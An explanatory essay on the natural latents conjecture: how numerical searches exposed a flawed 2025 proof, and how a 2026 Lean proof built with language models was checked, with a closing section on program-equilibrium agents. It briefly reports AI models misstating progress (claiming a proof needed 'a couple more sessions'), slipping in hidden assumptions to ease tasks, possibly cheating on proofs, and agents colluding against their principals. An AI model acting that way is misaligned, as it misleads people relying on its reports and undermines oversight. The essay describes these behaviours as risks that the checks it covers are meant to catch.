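A second method is to vary the optimiser. If neither algorithm finds a counterexample but the second comes closer to a violation, the first had not reached the best possible value. If both stop at the same value, that is evidence only if they are likely to fail in different ways. Changing the random seed rarely makes their failures differ, but changing the score, the way the program represents candidates, or the precision of the arithmetic is more likely to. For example, many restarts with the ordinary Ingleton score failed to beat the four-atom distribution. After Matúš and Csirmaz had refuted the four-atom conjecture by other means, Boston and Nan beat that distribution, even with two-valued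 variables, by optimising a modified score.

The third method compares search spaces and doesn't need a known counterexample. A two-valued variable can be treated as a three-valued one in which one value has probability zero, so the best score over three-valued variables must be at least as good as the best over two-valued ones. If the larger search reports a worse score, it has missed a better object that the smaller search found. The larger search should start from random points, because starting it from the smaller search's best result would guarantee a pass. Passing doesn't show that the larger search found the best object, since both searches may have missed it. The test matters most for large spaces, where optimisers tend to get stuck. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that local optima quickly became a worse problem as the number of values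 grew.

Whatever these tests suggest, it is sensible to allow for unknown faults. Stone and colleagues never put a sensor's chance of detection above 0.9, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved too optimistic in earlier searches. With the same cap on d, one search that finds nothing can raise p from 0.5 to at most 0.91.

Other people can estimate d only if they know what the search covered. Gladkov and colleagues write that most failed attempts to refute the bunkbed conjecture went unreported. For their own search, they report the graph sizes and the numbers of samples and runs, so a reader can work out that it could not have detected the violation.

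## How did a numerical search overturn a proof about natural latents?

In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood told John Wentworth and David Lorell that a theorem Wentworth and Lorell had published in August was false. Gillen and Harwood had only wanted to know how far they could tighten the theorem's bound, but their numerical search found a counterexample. The theorem was the first step in a longer proof about natural latents.

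### The bias of a die

Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Call the first batch of rolls X and the second Y. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what someone observes, although nobody observes it directly. Here the latent Λ is the bias of the die. It is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X gives no further information about Y.
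- **Redundancy:** either batch on its own is enough to work out Λ.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses this example and adds that the conditions hold only "to reasonable precision". A thousand rolls typically give the probability of each face to within about one percentage point. The exact bias mediates perfectly between the batches, but no finite number of rolls determines it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it possible to determine from the rolls, but leaves a slight dependence between the batches. The theory therefore has to allow for some error in both conditions.

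The theory of natural latents is motivated by the problem of translating between minds. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X and Y but may have quite different internal models. Each agent has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then any mediating latent Bob uses determines it. Roughly, this is because Alice's latent is something X and Y have in common, and Bob's accounts for everything they have in common.

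The approximate version has a short proof. Write A for Alice's latent and B for Bob's. Suppose that I(X;Y|B) is at most ε₁, and that H(A|X) and H(A|Y) are both at most ε₂. Then

H(A|B) = I(A;X|B) + H(A|B,X) ≤ I(A;X|B) + ε₂,

and I(A;X|B) is at most I(X;Y|B) + H(A|Y), so H(A|B) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂. For example, take two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Alice's latent is the side that came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the exact bias. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Alice's latent, so Bob's latent determines it to within about 0.12 bits.

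Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob might use X as his latent, since X trivially accounts for its own dependence on Y, or he might use Y. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X and also a function of Y, which is the redundancy condition. For example, if temperature is a natural latent, a person and an AI system that make the same predictions could each express the other's notion of temperature in their own terms.

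### Two strengths of redundancy

The guarantee uses a strong form of redundancy, in which X and Y each nearly fix the value of Λ. A latent of this kind is deterministic. Its errors are

I(X;Y|Λ), H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y).

A stochastic natural latent has to meet a weaker condition. Once someone has seen X, Y must tell them almost nothing more about Λ, and vice versa, but Λ may remain uncertain. The errors are

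I(X;Y|Λ), I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y).

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggested an everyday example. The temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, then the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, because a person who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from their skin. It isn't deterministic, because a clear mirror is compatible with many temperatures. But whether the temperature is on the foggy or the clear side of the threshold is a nearby deterministic latent.

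Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, some deterministic natural latent has errors of at most a constant times ε. This is the conjecture for which they offered $500.

The claim is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. The possible pairs of X and Y fall into blocks, and each value of X or Y appears in only one block. Within a block, X and Y are independent, so the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. When the errors are small but not zero, the blocks are no longer cleanly separated, and there is no obvious label.

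A proof would have been useful because stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees. According to the online version of *Natural Latents*, an earlier paper based on stochastic latents needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout.

### Resampling

The proof that appeared in August 2025 begins by replacing the latent Λ with Λ′, a value drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given Y. In the mirror example, this means looking at the glass and picking a temperature at random from those that fit. Λ′ depends on X only through Y, so one of the redundancy errors, I(Λ′;X|Y), is exactly zero.

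The other redundancy error, I(Λ′;Y|X), is harder to bound. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) states that it is at most 9ε if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε. The argument has three steps.

1. **Shrink the errors.** Let Γ equal Λ with probability p and some fixed, uninformative value otherwise. This multiplies every error in the theorem by p and leaves their ratios unchanged. If the theorem fails anywhere, it therefore also fails for arbitrarily small errors, and it is enough to prove it for those.
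2. **Replace KL divergence with a distance.** Each error is a KL divergence between the true distribution and one that meets the condition exactly. For small errors, the proof takes D(P‖Q) to be approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)², with natural logarithms. Apart from the factor of 2, this is an ordinary squared distance between two lists of numbers, the square roots of the probabilities.
3. **Add up the distances.** Go from P(Λ|Y) to P(Λ|X,Y), then to P(Λ|X), and then to P(Λ′|X). Each of the three stages is at most √(ε/2) long on average. The whole trip is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

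The second half of the longer proof improves the resampled latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another, then merges values of the latent that imply the same distribution for X. The resulting latent is deterministic. In reply to a reader, Wentworth and Lorell explained that this half can fail for a latent that hasn't been resampled, so the whole proof depended on the bound.

The numerical evidence seemed consistent with the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had run an optimiser that made I(Λ′;Y|X) as large as possible for a given sum of the two original errors. The highest ratio visible in the plot was about 4 (0.02 to 0.005). If both original errors are ε, their sum is 2ε, and a ratio of 4 corresponds to 8ε, just below the proved limit of 9ε. In the worst cases one original error was five to ten times the other, so they thought the true limit might be nearer 4ε. They also saw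 how a proof might establish that limit, by bounding the distance between P(Λ|Y) and P(Λ|X) directly and so removing an intermediate step. Another plot, which also counted the mediation error, suggested a ratio of only about 1.

The plot was weaker support than it looked. The first step of the proof, which is correct, shows that the worst ratio can only stay the same or rise as the errors shrink. A ratio of 4 at an error of 0.005 therefore means that the worst ratio is at least 4, but the plot couldn't set an upper limit.

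### A ratio above 10

Gillen and Harwood had planned to try for the $500, but the proof came out just before they started, so they decided to work through it and improve the constant instead. According to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they took about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to understand and verify it.

Reading the proof had not been enough to find the flaw. In an early comment, Gillen said he was "kinda suspicious" of the shrinking step, which felt like magic to him, but that everything else made sense. By the time the two ran their own search, they had checked each step and felt confident in all of them. They wanted numerical support for a smaller constant before trying to prove one, but the search found a distribution for which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the original errors.

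One of the researchers was "totally convinced" that the result was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. The suspicion was reasonable, because the program used ordinary floating-point numbers, which did occasionally go wrong, and nearly all the probability in the example sat on a single outcome, so the errors depended on the tiny remainder. They then recalculated the example with SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program that can carry as many digits as the user asks for, and the ratio was still above 10.

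When they reported this in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, it emerged that Wentworth and Lorell's own searches had produced similar violations, with almost all the weight on one outcome, which they had attributed to numerical error. Both teams had found counterexamples but at first discounted them because they trusted the proof, which is normally better evidence than a numerical result.

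Wentworth and Lorell reran the calculation with some parameters as small as 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹ and found that they could keep increasing the violation. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened their examples until the ratio had no upper limit, so replacing 9 with a larger constant wouldn't make the theorem true. SymPy also had a bug that sometimes dropped digits without warning, and the pair later moved to Mathematica.

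### Where the proof goes wrong

The approximation in the second step is sound when Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome. But the first step shrinks the errors by making every informative value of the latent rarer under both distributions, while leaving Q/P unchanged.

Take a variable with two outcomes, and let z be a small number. Under P the first outcome has probability zp, and under Q it has probability zq. Then

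D(P‖Q) = zp ln(p/q) + (1 − zp) ln[(1 − zp)/(1 − zq)].

For small z, the second term is approximately z(q − p), which gives

D(P‖Q) ≈ z[p ln(p/q) − p + q].

The proof used 2Σ(√P − √Q)² instead. The likely outcome contributes almost nothing to that sum, so it is approximately 2z(√p − √q)². With p = 1, the two formulas compare as follows:

| q | KL divergence | Value used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
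| 0.81 | 0.021z | 0.020z |
| 0.01 | 3.6z | 1.6z |
| 0.000001 | 12.8z | 2.0z |

Both columns are proportional to z, so shrinking z doesn't change their ratio. As q falls, the KL divergence grows without limit, while the value used in the proof never exceeds 2z.

The mistake is easy to miss because the neglected part of the approximation does vanish as z goes to zero. But the part kept in the proof vanishes at the same rate, so the neglected part never becomes small relative to it. In their first reply, Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that the neglected part vanishes and suggested that the flaw might not be fatal. After going through the code and the algebra, they agreed that there was a real problem.

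### A counterexample to check by hand

A simple case shows that the theorem itself is false, not just that its proof has an invalid step. Suppose a machine breaks down on any given day with probability q, and its faulty warning light comes on during half of breakdowns and never at other times. Let Y record whether the machine has broken down and X whether the light is on, and let the latent Λ be a copy of X.

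This is a very good natural latent. The mediation error is zero because X and Y are independent given X, and I(Λ;Y|X) is zero because X fixes Λ. The only error is I(Λ;X|Y), the uncertainty about the light given the state of the machine. It is one bit on days when the machine breaks down, so it averages q bits.

Resampling means looking at the machine and, if it has broken down, tossing a coin to set Λ′. In effect it adds a second warning light, as unreliable as the first and independent of it once the machine has broken down. The error to check is how much the state of the machine tells someone about the second light when they can already see the first. Almost always the first light is off, and they give the second a probability of only about q/4 of being on. If the machine has in fact broken down, the true probability is 1/2. Such days are rare, but the discrepancy on them is enormous, and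 KL divergence grows with its logarithm:

I(Λ′;Y|X) ≈ (q/4) · [log₂(1/q) + 1.44].

| q | Largest error before (bits) | Error after (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.03 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.3 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 75 |

The ratio grows without limit as q approaches zero. The theorem required every combination of values to have positive probability. Some combinations here have zero probability, but replacing those zeros with small enough positive numbers barely changes the errors.

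The table also suggests why a plot could look reassuring. The ratio rises by only about 2.5 each time q falls by a factor of a thousand, which is hard to see at errors of ordinary size. In this family, the ratio exceeds 9 only when q is below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, where a violation looks much like a rounding problem.

The example refutes a step of the proof but not the conjecture, so Lakatos would have called it a local counterexample. Λ is a copy of X, so it is already a deterministic natural latent, with an error of q, and does not need to be resampled.

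### Looking for a replacement

In their first assessment, soon after the flaw was found, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% confident that it was fatal to "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. They had expected to base nearly all their later work on natural latents on the result. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't need the conjecture, because it assumes a deterministic latent from the start. But Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that this assumption loses little generality.

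One idea was to sum over the latent before measuring errors, so that only errors in the predictions about X and Y counted. A reader asked whether this would make redundancy trivial. It would, because the distribution that meets a redundancy condition exactly has the same joint distribution of X and Y as the original, so the error would always be zero.

They also made a conjecture they called chainability. It concerns forcing a distribution P to satisfy one condition exactly, as resampling does, and then forcing the result to satisfy another. The conjecture is that the KL divergence from P to the final distribution is at most a constant times the sum of the two separate errors. A quick numerical test of one case found no violation, even with a constant of 1. But Lorell used another numerical search to refute the most general version, which covered arbitrary diagrams of dependence between variables.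 This time they accepted the result at once and narrowed the conjecture to the conditions they needed.

For the two redundancy conditions they soon had a proof, after some back and forth with a language model. Let S be the distribution after forcing Λ to depend only on Y, and let R be the distribution after then forcing it to depend only on X. Let Q be the result of forcing Λ to depend only on X straight away. The theorem is

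D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof splits D(P‖R) exactly into D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R). Averaging P and S over Y for each value of X gives Q and R, respectively. Averaging never increases KL divergence, so D(Q‖R) is at most D(P‖S).

This bounds D(P‖R), but the lost theorem needs a bound on D(S‖R), which averages over the resampled distribution S instead of P. In the warning-light example, D(P‖R) is about 0.86q bits for tiny q, which is below the limit of q, but D(S‖R) is more than 10q at q = 10⁻¹². When the machine has broken down and the first light is off, Λ can't be 1 under P, but Λ′ is 1 half the time. That case makes D(S‖R) large, and an average over P gives it no weight.

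By the end of October there was a version of the theorem that works, with a different measure of error. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, compares each of two distributions with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P,Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

This is symmetric, and its square root is a true distance, so the triangle inequality holds exactly and the three-stage argument works. If all the original errors are at most ε, resampling removes one redundancy error and leaves the other at most (2√ε + √ε)² = 9ε, the same constant as before. The same limit holds for the mediation error, which the August theorem hadn't covered. In the warning-light example, resampling reduces the larger redundancy error from about 0.31q to about 0.28q.

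Lorell tested the bounds on three binary variables, using random distributions and an optimiser set up to search for violations, and found none. A reader had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a separate search, which also found none, though the reader hadn't read the code. After August, such checks could provide only weak evidence, and the case for the theorem rests on the proof.

Lorell wasn't sure whether the theory should switch to the new measure. KL divergence has a clear meaning as the loss in prediction or compression from using the wrong model, and one commenter argued that this is the loss minds would try to keep low when they settle on concepts. Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however badly a model misjudges a rare event, so a small Jensen-Shannon error can correspond to a relatively large KL error. The original conjecture, with errors in KL divergence, therefore remained open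 until a proof in 2026.

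## What did machines contribute to settling the natural latents conjecture?

Gillen and Harwood spent the months after October 2025 trying to prove or refute the conjecture, without success. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, published on 8 January 2026, they reported that long numerical searches had found no counterexample, and guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in the next year or two. Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a Lean proof of the conjecture, produced with language models.

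### Searching for a large ratio

For each distribution of X and Y, the search compared two numbers. S is the smallest total error that any latent Λ can achieve:

I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X).

D is the smallest total error of a deterministic latent Γ:

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y).

The conjecture is that D/S has an upper limit. D is zero whenever S is zero, so no single distribution can refute this. The search therefore looked for ways to vary the distribution that keep increasing D/S.

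A deterministic latent can always be a constant or a copy of X or Y. A constant has no redundancy error but explains none of the dependence between X and Y, so its total error is I(X;Y). A copy of X explains all the dependence, but Y alone doesn't fully determine X, so the total error is H(X|Y). Likewise, a copy of Y has total error H(Y|X). D is therefore at most the smallest of these three quantities.

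Harwood describes a test of how close D comes to that limit. X and Y are binary, and one parameter sets how strongly they are correlated. The optimiser chose the copy when the two were strongly correlated and the constant when they were nearly independent. Judging from the graph, Harwood thought D was never more than twice S.

The worst case in this family is easy to describe. X is a fair bit, and Y is X flipped with probability 0.11. The copy and the constant then cost the same, about half a bit each. A stochastic latent can do much better. Let Λ be a bit that usually matches X and Y when they agree, with a 5% chance of being wrong, and that is a coin toss when they disagree. The errors in bits are:

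| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy (both) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Noisy bit | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.275 |

The ratio is 0.500/0.275, or about 1.82. Gillen and Harwood used Mathematica to derive a formula for the best noisy bit that involves a root of a sixth-degree polynomial, and calculated a peak ratio of 1.81792. They showed that every small change to this latent makes it worse. They did not rule out that a very different latent could do better, so they call the result almost a proof for fair bits. Making X or Y biased did not produce a higher ratio.

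For variables with three values, they had no formula, so they used two nested searches. The outer search used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next distribution to try based on the results so far. For each distribution, the inner search looked for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic one. After tens of hours of searching, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79.

That figure is too low, because three-valued distributions include the two-valued ones, so the largest ratio must be at least 1.82. The optimiser missed distributions or latents that the smaller search found.

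If the optimiser in the inner search misses the best stochastic latent, it overestimates S, which makes the ratio too small and can hide a counterexample. If it misses the best deterministic latent, it overestimates D, which makes the ratio too large and can produce a false counterexample. A few of the three-valued runs gave larger ratios, but these came from bad local optima. Researchers will recheck a suspiciously large ratio, but a ratio of 1.5 gives no sign that the true value might be 2.5, so the errors that go unnoticed will mostly be ones that hide counterexamples.

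For small variables, the invented kind is avoidable because a program can find D exactly by trying every deterministic latent. Each one sorts the possible pairs of X and Y values into groups. There are 15 ways to sort the four pairs of two binary variables and 21,147 ways to sort the nine pairs of two three-valued variables. Stochastic latents form a continuous space, so a program can't find S by trying them all.

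Gillen and Harwood called their evidence moderately strong. Besides the failed searches, they pointed out that the conjecture is true when the errors are exactly zero and seems to be true when Jensen-Shannon divergence replaces KL divergence.

They were less successful with proofs. One plan was to show that S is never smaller than some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). Since D is at most that smallest quantity, the conjecture would follow. A commenter refuted this bound with an example. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are otherwise independent. All three quantities equal k bits, but the shared half is an exact natural latent, so S is zero. The example is consistent with the conjecture, because the shared half is also deterministic and D is therefore zero too. But it shows that copies and constants are not enough in general.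 With k = 1, each variable has four values, just beyond the sizes the search had covered.

Another plan was to write the stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones, which is often possible. Because KL divergence is convex, the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of the errors of its parts. This gives an upper bound on the stochastic error, but the proof needed a lower bound. Known inequalities in the other direction gave a constant that grew without bound for lopsided mixtures.

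### The theorem

Lorell's theorem has the following form. There is a constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values, some deterministic function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

for every latent Λ. In the notation above, D ≤ C · S.

The theorem implies the version of the conjecture with the $500 prize. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each deterministic error is at most 3Cε. The theorem is slightly stronger than the prize version because the same Γ works for every Λ and the bound is still useful when two of the stochastic errors are far smaller than the third.

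The first proved value of C was 1771. With a value that large, the theorem is informative only for very good latents. A constant latent already guarantees that D is at most I(X;Y), so if X and Y share 10 bits of information, the theorem improves on that bound only if S is below 10/1771, about 0.006 bits. The withdrawn 2025 proof had seemed to give a constant of 9.

Lorell had spent about a month trying ways to use language models to formalise statements and prove them in Lean. Lorell left a prose proof out of the announcement because the argument is "not suitable for even impolite human company", and did not try to explain where 1771 comes from. Asked whether the proof showed why the problem was so hard, Lorell replied "No idea" and said that not having gone over the proof's details carefully was both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean.

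Other people had tried the same thing and failed. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background. The model reported a similar result with a large constant, but it had found and fixed flaws in its argument dozens of times, so the researcher could not tell how much of it was real. When asked to formalise the proof, the model kept saying it needed only a couple more sessions, and the researcher gave up after a week. Another contributor had regularly spent leftover usage on the conjecture without success. It is hard to say how much of the difference was due to Lorell's method and how much to luck. These attempts do show why Lean mattered, since a prose proof is weak evidence when the model has already withdrawn several versions, while a formal proof that compiles doesn't depend on the model's record.

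### Closing in on the constant

Once the Lean code was public, other people could improve the constant C without understanding the whole proof. A contributor working with Claude Fable lowered it to 698. Further Lean proofs brought it to 517 and then to 96. Alexis Olson then rewrote the whole argument as a single proof, using work by Lorell, Gillen and another contributor, and showed that C can be below 7. If X and Y share 10 bits, the theorem now gives a nontrivial bound whenever S is below about 1.4 bits.

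Olson also published a blueprint, which lays out the structure of the argument alongside the Lean code. Someone opened a prediction market on how low the constant would be by the end of September.

The other question is how small C can be. Gillen and Harwood's searches had suggested about 1.82, and Lorell, who kept getting a similar number while developing the proof, put the true value at about 1.838. Both figures were too low. Contributors to the same discussion raised the proved lower bound to 1.948 and then reported 1.96, and one wondered whether the answer might be exactly 2. A later computer proof showed that C must be larger than 2 by giving an explicit distribution, built on 30 points around a circle, for which the ratio exceeds 2. That proof uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, and nobody has yet formalized it in Lean.

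Search is well suited to finding lower bounds of this kind, because they hold even if the stochastic latent it finds isn't the best one. Suppose someone exhibits a distribution, a latent with total error 0.25, and a proof that every deterministic latent has an error of at least 0.5. The ratio is then at least 2, and it is larger if a better stochastic latent exists. The hard part is establishing the claim about every deterministic latent. Two four-valued variables already allow more than 10 billion ways to group the 16 pairs of values, so larger variables require a proof instead of a check of every case.

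Olson also has a Lean proof that a factor of 2 is enough in the binary case. The general constant is above 2, so no search over binary variables could have found it. The conjecture is true, as the searches indicated, but they gave the wrong constant, largely because of which cases they covered. A 30-point example was far outside the range in which Gillen and Harwood could trust their optimiser.

The constant therefore lies between 2 and 7.

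### How people checked the proof

Since Lean's kernel had accepted the proof, the main risk was that the formal statement did not express the conjecture. One commenter warned that even a simple proof can establish something other than what its author intended.

Another researcher shared the concern, having seen models add assumptions that made the task easier. Before Lorell's announcement, this researcher had formalised the conjecture by hand, without AI. A short piece of connecting code was enough to derive that version from Lorell's theorem. If Lorell's statement had contained a hidden assumption or a wrong definition of mutual information, the derivation would probably have failed.

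The researcher then ran the result through a stricter checker than the ordinary Lean compiler. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the user supplies a challenge file, which contains the theorem with its proof missing, and a solution file from someone who may not be trustworthy. The program builds both files in a sandbox, which keeps them from interfering with the rest of the computer. It then makes three comparisons:

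- Every definition that the statement depends on must be the same in both files. This catches a solution that proves a theorem with the right wording but has quietly redefined one of its terms.
- The proof may use only the axioms that the user has listed.
- Lean's kernel must accept the whole solution when the program feeds it in again from the start. The user can also require a second, separately written kernel to accept it, in which case a false proof would have to get past both.

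The user still has to trust the challenge file, the sandbox and at least one kernel. The user must also not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling a Lean file can run code, and a malicious file could alter the challenge. In this case a person had written the challenge, so the researcher could say that the check required no trust in any AI output. The connecting code needed no separate review either, because the kernel checked it too.

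Some readers asked language models to review the proof instead. One had several models look for exploits and for differences between the formal statement and the intended one, and they found none. Another pointed out that a model reviewing a proof written by a similar model may share its approach, including any tendency to cheat. Such a review is therefore much weaker than the independent formalisation, though it can still be useful for details. When Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the proof of the 698 bound from a clean copy, it confirmed that the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that this bound belonged to a separate statement, while the main theorems in the public code, which a user would find first, still gave 1771.

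The extension to more than two variables shows how easily a person can miss a mismatch between a formal statement and the intended claim. With GPT-5.6 doing most of the work, a contributor obtained a Lean proof for any number of observed variables, with a constant that depends on that number. The contributor had read the formal statement and was happy with it, but later noticed, while answering a question, that it used the wrong kind of redundancy.

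With three or more variables, there are two natural versions of the condition. The strong version requires that any single variable be enough to work out the latent, while the weak version requires this only of any set that leaves out just one variable. Any two of the exclusive-or bits determine the third, so the complete list of their values meets the weak condition, but it fails the strong one because one bit alone leaves half of the list unknown. The contributor had meant to prove the theorem for strong natural latents but had proved it for weak ones. With two variables the versions coincide, because leaving out one leaves only the other, so nothing in the original theorem would have drawn attention to the choice. The contributor has since extended the Lean proof to the strong version, the weak one and everything in between.

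### A stronger version that fails

The same contributor disliked the way Lorell's theorem adds up the errors. Since it limits only the total, the deterministic latent might have a much larger mediation error than the stochastic one and make up for it elsewhere. A cleaner theorem would cap the mediation error exactly:

I(X;Y|Γ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ),

and then limit Γ's redundancy error to a constant times Λ's. A reader passed the problem to Claude Opus 5, which produced a counterexample.

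Let X be a fair bit and let Y be X flipped with probability q, as in Gillen and Harwood's search. The latent Λ reveals X with probability λ, decided by an independent coin, and otherwise shows a blank. Write h(q) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The errors of Λ are

I(X;Y|Λ) = (1 − λ) · I(X;Y),

I(Λ;X|Y) = λ · h(q),

I(Λ;Y|X) = 0.

The first line holds because all the dependence between X and Y remains when Λ is blank, and none remains when Λ shows X. The second line holds because Λ adds information beyond Y only when it isn't blank.

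Any deterministic latent Γ that respects the cap has a redundancy error of at least h(q). The constant latent is excluded because its mediation error is I(X;Y), which is above the cap for every positive λ. For the others, the four possible pairs can be placed at the corners of a square, in the order 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbouring corners share the value of X or the value of Y. If Γ differs between two neighbouring corners, someone who knows only the shared value is uncertain about Γ by h(q). That value comes up half the time, so this side of the square adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy error. Γ must return to its starting value after going once around the square, so if it changes at all, it changes on at least two sides, and the redundancy error is at least h(q). A copy of X has a redundancy error of exactly h(q).

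So the cheapest permitted Γ has a redundancy error of h(q), while Λ has λ · h(q). The ratio is 1/λ, which has no upper limit. For q = 0.11 and λ = 0.01, the errors in bits are:

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy (both) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Reveals X 1% of the time | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The cap of 0.495 bits rules out the constant latent by 0.005 bits. The next option has a redundancy error of 0.5 bits, compared with 0.005, a ratio of 100. The last column shows that all three latents have the same total error, so this hundredfold difference does not appear in the totals and this family does not contradict Lorell's theorem.

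The example depends on the cap being exact. If Γ's mediation error may exceed Λ's by 0.005 bits or slightly more, the constant latent is allowed again, and its redundancy error is zero. For any fixed allowance η, the constant latent is allowed once λ is at most η/I(X;Y), so the ratio in this family can't exceed I(X;Y)/η. Similarly, if Γ's mediation error can be up to twice Λ's, the ratio never exceeds 2.

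This happens because a stochastic latent can mix two deterministic ones by tossing a coin. Changing λ moves the mixture to any point on the line between the constant latent and the copy. A given pair of variables has only finitely many deterministic latents, with gaps between them, so a cap that falls just short of one forces a jump to the next. Adding up the errors avoids this, so the sum in Lorell's theorem does more than make the proof convenient.

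Claude also suggested a stronger statement that this example does not rule out, in which the mediation error counts w times as much as the redundancy errors in both totals. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. The theorem also gives a bound for any other fixed w, but that bound gets worse as w moves away from 1, so the question is whether a single constant works for every w. The contributor accepted the counterexample and is working on a weaker version of the capped statement.

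### How much the proof explains

A proof nobody has read closely can settle whether a conjecture is true without explaining why. One reader asked Lorell whether the problem was so hard because it needed a theory that doesn't exist yet, or because the conjecture wasn't a natural one. Either answer would help later work, but neither the 1771 proof nor its author could provide one.

Several participants hoped that a smaller constant would help. One argued that if the true value is about 2, a proof with a constant of 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem, while a nearly tight proof has less room for such steps. The researcher who had given up on Claude Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant. Olson's proof is the best candidate so far, but its constant may still be more than three times the true value.

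Lorell also wants a constructive proof, one that shows how to build Γ, and the theorem's practical value may depend on having one. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggested searching a dataset for three variables, each of which accounts for the dependence between the other two, since any such triple contains a stochastic natural latent. The next step would be to compute the deterministic latent it implies. The theorem now guarantees that a good one exists, but trying every way of sorting the pairs is feasible only for the smallest variables.

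Participants disagree about how much the result matters. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected it to support nearly all their later work. The contributor who proposed the capped version, and who had used many tokens on the problem, doubted that it was particularly important to the wider study of natural abstractions and described it mainly as a fun challenge. *The Plan*, a 2025 account of that wider programme, predicts that human understanding will be the main bottleneck even if AI takes over some of the research, partly because someone has to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. Lean can verify that a theorem is true, but deciding whether it was worth proving, and what to build on it, still takes someone who understands it.

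## How can a machine search among agents that read each other's source code?

The searches for natural latents could only estimate how good the best latent was, and a poor estimate can hide a counterexample. Another part of agent foundations avoids this problem because its candidates are simple programs that play a game against each other, and a computer can work out exactly what any two of them will do.

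The game is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but they defect if a comment is added to one of them. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead studied programs that act on what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour, however its code is written. Levine (2026) warns in *Math for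 AI safety* that AI agents able to read each other could collude against the people they work for.

### Acting on proofs

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express claims about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. The notation □φ means "PA proves φ".

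If PA proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, meaning defect while FairBot cooperates. It's less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem decides between them:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can verify this reasoning, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this.

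Modal agents generalise FairBot. A modal agent chooses its action based on which claims about its opponent are provable. These claims can be about how the opponent acts against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because a modal agent must treat two opponents alike if they provably behave alike.

### Evaluating a match by hand

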